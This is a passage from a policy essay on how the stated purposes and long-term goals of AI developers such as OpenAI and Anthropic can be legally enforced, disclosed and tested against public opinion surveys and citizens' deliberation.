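A charity must use its money for its stated purpose. When the purpose is to benefit everyone, no particular person is entitled to enforce it, so state attorneys general do so for the public. Donors can usually sue only if they have a special interest, such as a condition attached to their gift.

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's purpose. He had given it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His 2024 lawsuit claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI toward profit, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's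 lawyers answered that his donations had come with no conditions.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she agreed with the jury and dismissed both claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

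Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal might be hard to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Since the appeal concerns a decision about timing, even a win would probably only give him another chance to argue about the mission.

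The deadline for suing matters a great deal for promises about the distant future. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* describes a three-year window. OpenAI, which had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, argued that Musk couldn't claim any harm from before August 2021. The time limit in such cases generally starts when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the harm. A developer that announces a change therefore gives people a chance to object but also limits how long they have to sue.

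Suppose Merrow narrows its definition of "the most capable AI" slightly in 2028, 2030 and 2032. No single edit seems worth a lawsuit. By 2036 the one-fifth limit covers almost nothing, and a donor with a three-year deadline may be too late to challenge any of the edits. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust, which is a good reason not to rely on donors for enforcement.

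The release of the founders' emails showed that even a plaintiff who loses can force an organization to reveal what its leaders were aiming for. In this case, though, the public had to depend on a billionaire who had a grievance against the organization and a company that competed with it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, got further without a trial. In late 2024, OpenAI had announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. The open letter from Not For Private Gain, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asked the two officials in April 2025 to stop it. The letter argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because the nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, not to raise money for good causes. OpenAI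 dropped that part of the plan in May, after talks with both offices.

On October 28, 2025, the attorneys general allowed OpenAI's revised restructuring, with conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own rules would permit it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

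These conditions are stronger than anything a donor could have imposed, and stronger than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. But they cover only safety and security, and much of an end-state falls outside both. If OpenAI could safely build AI that left three companies with most of the world's income, its directors could weigh the mission against shareholders' returns when deciding whether to build it. The mission is only that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so an attorney general would struggle to prove that this outcome was a breach.

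The restructuring also removed OpenAI's more specific promise to cap its investors' profits and give anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The nonprofit received shares in the company instead. It may gain a lot from them, but the cap had been one of the few enforceable statements about who would get the wealth from AGI.

The two boards started with nearly the same members, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The attorneys general required some separation within a year. They can still investigate and sue if the foundation neglects its duties. But both are elected officials with many other cases, and their successors may care less about this one.

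### Anthropic's purpose and its trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, uses the same words. So investors can't say they were told of a different purpose, but the purpose doesn't answer any of the five questions about an end-state.

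Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance the company's public purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company. Courts will accept almost any balance if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Directors also owe people no duty merely because the public purpose would benefit them, so members of the public can't sue Anthropic for neglecting it.

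Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2 percent of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Going public therefore greatly lowered the threshold. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Two percent would be about 340 million shares, and each co-founder holds about 240 million, so no co-founder could have met that threshold alone. Now even a small pension fund can meet the $2 million threshold. It would still have to persuade a judge that the directors' decision was indefensible, and it would need to care enough about humanity's long-term benefit to sue a company whose profits it shares.

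Public benefit corporation status helps directors who want to put the public first, but does much less to compel directors who don't. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's offer to buy Twitter as an example of how the status can help. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk with a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have had to consider more than the price.

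Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly because it didn't think legal latitude was enough. Trustees with no financial stake in the company elect and can remove a majority of the board. If they believe the directors are neglecting the company's purpose, they can replace them without proving anything in court. This is probably the strongest protection for Anthropic's purpose, because the trustees can act before a dispute reaches a judge and don't need a narrow definition of "benefit".

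The trust shares control of Anthropic with the founders. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Its four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

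The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the required majority was to rise over time because commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. Few developers have made a commitment that gets harder to break as the temptation to break it grows. But the trustees have to decide for themselves what benefits humanity, and an outsider can't tell whether they are protecting the trust's purpose or substituting their own view of it. A published end-state would give trustees and outsiders something to compare the board's decisions with.

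### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares has to be unusually candid about its risks, because investors can sue over misleading statements in the offering documents without having to prove intent to deceive. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for those. Such a document would be useful, but a company could list every way its AI might hurt the public without stating what it hoped to achieve.

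The filing does disclose that Anthropic must balance investors' returns against other interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. The duty evidently didn't deter many of them, since CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

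Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI and how much it would sacrifice for safety, to sound like a normal company. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this, and that it won't slow the frontier on its own. Readers can learn more about where the company is heading from these statements than from its public benefit purpose. The plan is in tension with Amodei's proposal for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two are compatible if every developer faces the same limits, but investors have heard about the plan and legislators about the limits.

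### Words that a court will and won't enforce

American courts often dismiss a listed company's lofty statements as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Google featured "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and ABC News notes that the words weren't legally binding.

A court may not hold a company to even a detailed code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its standards of business conduct. Investors sued over the published standards and the company's praise of its own ethics. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Hewlett-Packard, reasoning that the code was aspirational and was not a claim that everyone complied with it. A judge could treat Merrow's hopes for 2045 the same way.

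Courts are stricter when people lie about what they currently intend. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 English case, a company's directors asked the public for loans, saying they would use the money to improve the company's buildings and expand its business, when they really needed it to pay debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit because a person's intention is a fact, even when it concerns the future. American law has a similar rule. So Merrow wouldn't be liable just because power ended up concentrated in 2045, but it might be if its directors had raised money in 2026 by promising to share power while planning to keep it.

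Proving what someone intended is hard without internal documents, but investors sometimes win such cases. *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Twitter's former shareholders won a verdict against Musk over claims that he had tried to manipulate the company's stock price before buying it. Musk has appealed. Those shareholders, however, can claim a financial loss. If Merrow broke its promise to share power, an investor might get richer and so have nothing to claim.

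Consumer protection cases don't require a stock-market loss, and regulators have used them to enforce published promises. The Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it anyway. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. But Facebook's promises concerned the product people were using. To enforce Merrow's end-state, a regulator would have to show that customers chose its chatbot partly because of what Merrow said about the distribution of computing power. A few probably did, but most wanted help with everyday tasks such as email.

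### Laws on risks and safeguards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also describe the intended uses of each new model and report serious incidents to the state. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible could plausibly fall under this rule, but a promise to share power would not.

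The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its share offering, so by the earlier test of whether a promise holds, the fine does almost nothing to discourage a breach. Bad publicity and the risk of tougher laws are probably stronger deterrents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out commitments for signatories to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to document their models. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering developers' aims, because it requires technical documentation of what a model is "designed to optimise for". That phrase refers to the training objective, such as predicting text, and developers give the documentation to regulators on request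 rather than to the public.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing program. It would also require the Department of Energy to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The government would therefore have to think about end-states, but developers wouldn't have to disclose theirs. None of these measures would require a developer to say who should hold power once very powerful AI exists.

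A law that did require this might be unconstitutional in the United States. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An end-state statement consists largely of such opinions. States can more easily require companies to disclose facts. xAI is challenging another California law, which makes developers disclose what is in their training data, but a district court refused to block it, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A state would therefore have a better chance of requiring Merrow to publish its share of computing power than its view of the ideal share.

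### Does liability make companies vague?

A lawyer advising Merrow would probably prefer the vague draft. If the company says that "power should be broadly shared", it has little to fear from a lawsuit, but a one-fifth limit gives a plaintiff a number to measure the company against.

Nike's history supports the worry that companies may publish less if they can be sued over their public statements. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it for false advertising. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the main question, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. In 2005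 it published a new report that named more than 700 factories.

The lawsuit silenced Nike for only a few years, and the company then became more specific than before. By then activists and universities were demanding factory names, and some competitors faced the same pressure. AI developers face no comparable pressure to publish an end-state, so a developer that stopped discussing its goal for legal reasons might not resume.

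One remedy is to protect honest statements about the future. American securities law has done this for listed companies since 1995, and it expressly covers management's plans and objectives. A company is generally safe from investors' lawsuits if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. The accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after the law passed. That suggests liability had held some of them back, though investors ask for sales forecasts anyway.

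The protection doesn't apply to a company's initial public offering, so it didn't cover Anthropic's filing. It is also seriously flawed as a model for end-states, because some courts have read it as protecting even a forecast that the company knew was false, provided the warnings were good enough. Under such a rule, a developer could announce that it wanted to share power, warn that circumstances might change, and plan all along to keep control.

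Another remedy is to require developers to explain changes to their stated goals. SB 53 already does this for safety frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a similar rule had covered OpenAI's charter, the company might have had to explain in April 2026 why its new principles left out the promise to stand aside. The rule wouldn't have forced OpenAI to keep the promise, and the explanation might have been bland. But outsiders would have learned of the change without having to compare the two documents, and a false explanation would have been a new statement that someone could challenge.

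Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their purpose, including the objectives and standards the board has set. Merrow could use its certificate of incorporation to require that these reports be public, quote every earlier version of its end-state and explain each change.

The two remedies work better together, because protection makes the one-fifth limit less risky to write down and a duty to explain makes it harder to drop quietly. A legislature could offer the protection only to developers that accept the duty, and deny it to any that lied about their aims when they stated them. Since no developer would have to publish an end-state, this would also raise fewer First Amendment problems than requiring publication. Merrow's lawyer might then prefer the specific draft, as long as it matched the directors'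 private emails.

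## Surveys and public deliberation about AI's long-term goals

The law gives ordinary people almost no say over the world a developer is trying to build, but developers, governments and pollsters can still ask them about it. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about powerful AI since 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have asked people how the companies' models should behave. Questions that let people choose between descriptions of several whole end-states are much harder to find.

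### What Americans say about superintelligence

The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute sponsored. It polled 2,000 American adults in the week before October 5, 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, including planning military campaigns and designing better AI. They were also told that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Sixty-four percent said that it should not be developed at all, or should be developed only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Sixteen percent said that it should be developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

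The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated these results when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible. Tegmark's 95 percent therefore includes about 11 percent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business, as well as everyone with mixed views or none.

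Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The standards included preventing AI from evading human control, so they offered much of what a supporter of the ban might want. Campaigners for and against a ban could give opposite impressions of public support by each quoting only one of these results.

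Three surveys from September 2026 used other wordings. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Data for Progress asked about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Respondents couldn't support the pause alone. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette asked whether companies should build superintelligence, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of AI development.

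| Survey | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never or only once controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, from opt-in panels | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause plus a permanent ban | 68% to 25% |
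| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligence | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide | Pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

A poll's sponsor also matters. AI Impacts, a research group, describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocacy organization that favors caution, and warns that Data for Progress may have an agenda. But pollsters without such a cause also find a cautious public. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults recruited by random sampling, 64 percent of whom said AI was developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent, even though 16 percent said they weren't sure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans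 want to slow AI, not stop it.

Americans clearly want slower development and human control. It's much less clear that most want a permanent ban, because a question that offers only a ban or nothing can't distinguish people who want a ban from those who want strict rules.

### Who people want to decide

Surveys seem to disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Yet voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24.

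The two results are closer than they look. Fox News divided government into three options, which together received 61 percent, so the industry came first only because support for government was split among them.

The Future of Life Institute's survey asked adults to say who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations ranked first, just ahead of national regulatory agencies, and AI companies ranked fourth. Adults who knew least about what AI can already do were the most likely to choose the companies.

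Americans also have little trust in the people running AI companies, with 74 percent telling Quinnipiac they had not much or none. But they don't have an obvious alternative, since 39 percent of the adults in Labow's survey said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed on letting the public decide AI's future instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and a target of the AI industry. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, though, and "the public" could mean Congress, a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

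### Whether people can judge end-states

Quick surveys may not capture what people would want on reflection. AI came last among the 13 issues in the poll Gold describes, so many respondents had probably spent little time thinking about it. People also support policies that are hard to combine. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause and at least as many supported regulating AI like ordinary software, so at least a quarter must have supported both.

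Voters can give AI a lower priority than issues such as grocery prices and still feel strongly about it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Americans hate AI with an intensity that multiple-choice answers capture poorly.

Their answers also suggest what an end-state statement should cover. In the institute's survey, 65 percent said that concentrating power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 66 percent said the same about human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI acting on its own. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that people were much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. The public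 seems to care a lot about who holds power and what people still decide, and developers have published little detail on either subject.

People can form a reasonable opinion on whether one company should control most of the world's computing power without understanding how to train a model. But they need experts to explain what might follow from each choice, and time to question them. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a weekend of briefings and discussion, and the most polarizing policies lost support even among the party that had favored them. However, those voters were discussing familiar subjects such as immigration and health care, and had more experience of them than anyone has of superintelligence.

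### A petition for a prohibition

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025, is a petition, not a survey. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among its first supporters, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures. Because people chose whether to sign, the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of the share of the public that agrees.

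Even the signatories seem to want different end-states. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the petition was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If scientists proved superintelligence safe and the public came to like it, Russell might be satisfied, but Moore might keep campaigning. The petition's wording lets them work together for now, as the legislators did in the earlier example of a safety rule.

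The institute would also have to decide how to measure buy-in. In its own survey, the baseline is the 16 percent who would let development go ahead without special conditions. A target of, say, 60 percent wouldn't be enough by itself. The institute should also settle the question, the sample and the pollster before anyone knows which answer will be convenient, because the AI Policy Institute moved support for the same ban by 42 points just by changing the alternative offered to respondents.

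### What companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an early experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose more than 1,100 rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organizers turned the proposals with broad support into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

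Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own. The two were about equally capable, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic didn't adopt the whole document, but it later took a principle about respecting people with disabilities from the project and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

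The method worked partly because it left out points of disagreement. Participants split over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the organizers included neither view. This is sensible when writing rules for a chatbot that everyone will use, but a developer describing an end-state can't avoid such questions. If Merrow cut every divisive sentence from its specific draft, the result would probably be much like its vague draft.

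In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI suggested questions such as how a chatbot should discuss public figures or present disputed views, and said the results would not bind the company for the time being. The teams built tools for online discussion and for finding common ground, but they had trouble reaching people with poor internet access and found that opinions could change often. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on this work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions later pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

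OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's rankings of chatbot responses with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. The model ranked the same responses. People agreed with it about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

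OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its staff weighed dangers the participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. The company was also less likely to change its most authoritative rules, and it didn't show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI acknowledges most of these problems, including doubts about whether such a heavily automated process is legitimate.

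All three projects were about how a model should behave. Anthropic came closer to asking what future to build when it had Claude interview about 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, on their hopes and fears about AI. It published the results in March 2026. But hopes such as having more time with one's children are compatible with almost any distribution of power, and Anthropic didn't give users a plan to accept or reject. None of these exercises included a question about whether to build superintelligence or who should control it.

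The two kinds of input can conflict. A person might want a chatbot to be polite, impartial and obedient, and also want nobody to build a more powerful one. OpenAI could satisfy all of that person's preferences about the chatbot's behavior while working toward a world they oppose.

### Four problems with asking about end-states

The surveys above cover only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. A company's users don't represent humanity well either, because they exclude people who avoid AI or can't get it. Even OpenAI's 19-country exercise required participants to read English. Choosing participants by a worldwide lottery would help. In 2021 the organizers of the Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people this way and gave them interpreters and local support. An assembly of that size based strictly on population would have about four Americans and 35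 people from China and India. It couldn't include someone from every country, but it would represent the people affected by a global technology much better than a poll of likely American voters.

**Who writes the question?** Suppose 99 people consider Merrow's three possible worlds. In world A, Merrow's AI runs the economy. In world B, forty governments share power under a treaty. In world C, everyone stops advancing AI once it is about as able as a good scientist.

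| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 33 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 66 votes to 33, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A by the same margin. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the winner. If Merrow wants A to win, it can have people choose between B and C first, then put the winner, B, against A. No wording can remove this problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet and later the political economist Duncan Black studied.

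Majority preferences can go in a circle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Organizers can at least reveal this by having people rank all the options and publishing the full rankings. If the preferences do go in a circle, nobody should claim that the public chose an end-state. The AI Policy Institute's results don't, since voters preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation. End-states have more parts than those policies, which leaves more room for circular preferences.

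In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is very large. Many decisions don't require countries to agree, because one can let AI judge parking disputes while another forbids it. A ceiling on AI's abilities would need wider agreement, since a system built in one country could affect everyone. Organizers could require majorities in several regions instead of adding all the votes together, so that two or three populous countries couldn't decide for the rest. Some proposals would then fail, and developers would know they needed a treaty, because a better survey wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

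People may see little reason to take part in a consultation if nobody has to act on their proposals. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly selected French citizens to propose climate policies, and promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. He later rejected or weakened many of them. The government had benefited from the citizens' work without giving them power over the final decision. In 2021 the citizens gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals.

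British Columbia did better in 2004, when its government asked 160 randomly selected citizens to consider a new voting system and promised in advance to put any system they recommended to a referendum. The citizens spent most of a year learning, holding hearings and deliberating. Almost 58 percent of voters supported their proposal, just short of the 60 percent required, so the province kept its old system. Merrow could make a similar promise, though only a government could hold the referendum.

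### Whether to publish before asking

People can work out what they want without a developer's draft. British Columbia's citizens started without a government proposal, and OpenAI's participants gave useful opinions without reading the Model Spec. But OpenAI needed a written rulebook to compare with their answers, and because the Spec is public, outsiders can check whether it changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it "a public reference point" that people can use to understand and criticize the company's approach. An end-state statement could serve the same purpose. Without one, Merrow could collect thousands of opinions about the future and nobody outside the company would know whether they had affected its plans.

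Publishing a single draft first could still narrow what people feel able to choose. If Merrow asks people to choose between its one-fifth limit on computing power and no limit, most may choose the limit, though they might prefer a one-tenth limit or public ownership if somebody suggested it. The AI Policy Institute's results make this a serious worry, although nobody has tested it with a developer's end-state.

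Keeping the draft secret wouldn't solve the problem. People would have more options to discuss, but Merrow would go on building toward its draft, and they would have less chance of stopping it. Merrow should therefore publish its draft, say which parts it is willing to change, and pay an independent organizer to present it alongside serious alternatives written by its critics.

The organizer could also test whether the draft narrows people's choices. Half of the discussion groups, chosen at random, would describe the future they want before reading Merrow's draft, and the other half would read the draft first. All the groups would then consider the same alternatives. If the groups that read the draft first were much more likely to accept the one-fifth limit, Merrow would have good reason to discount some of that support.
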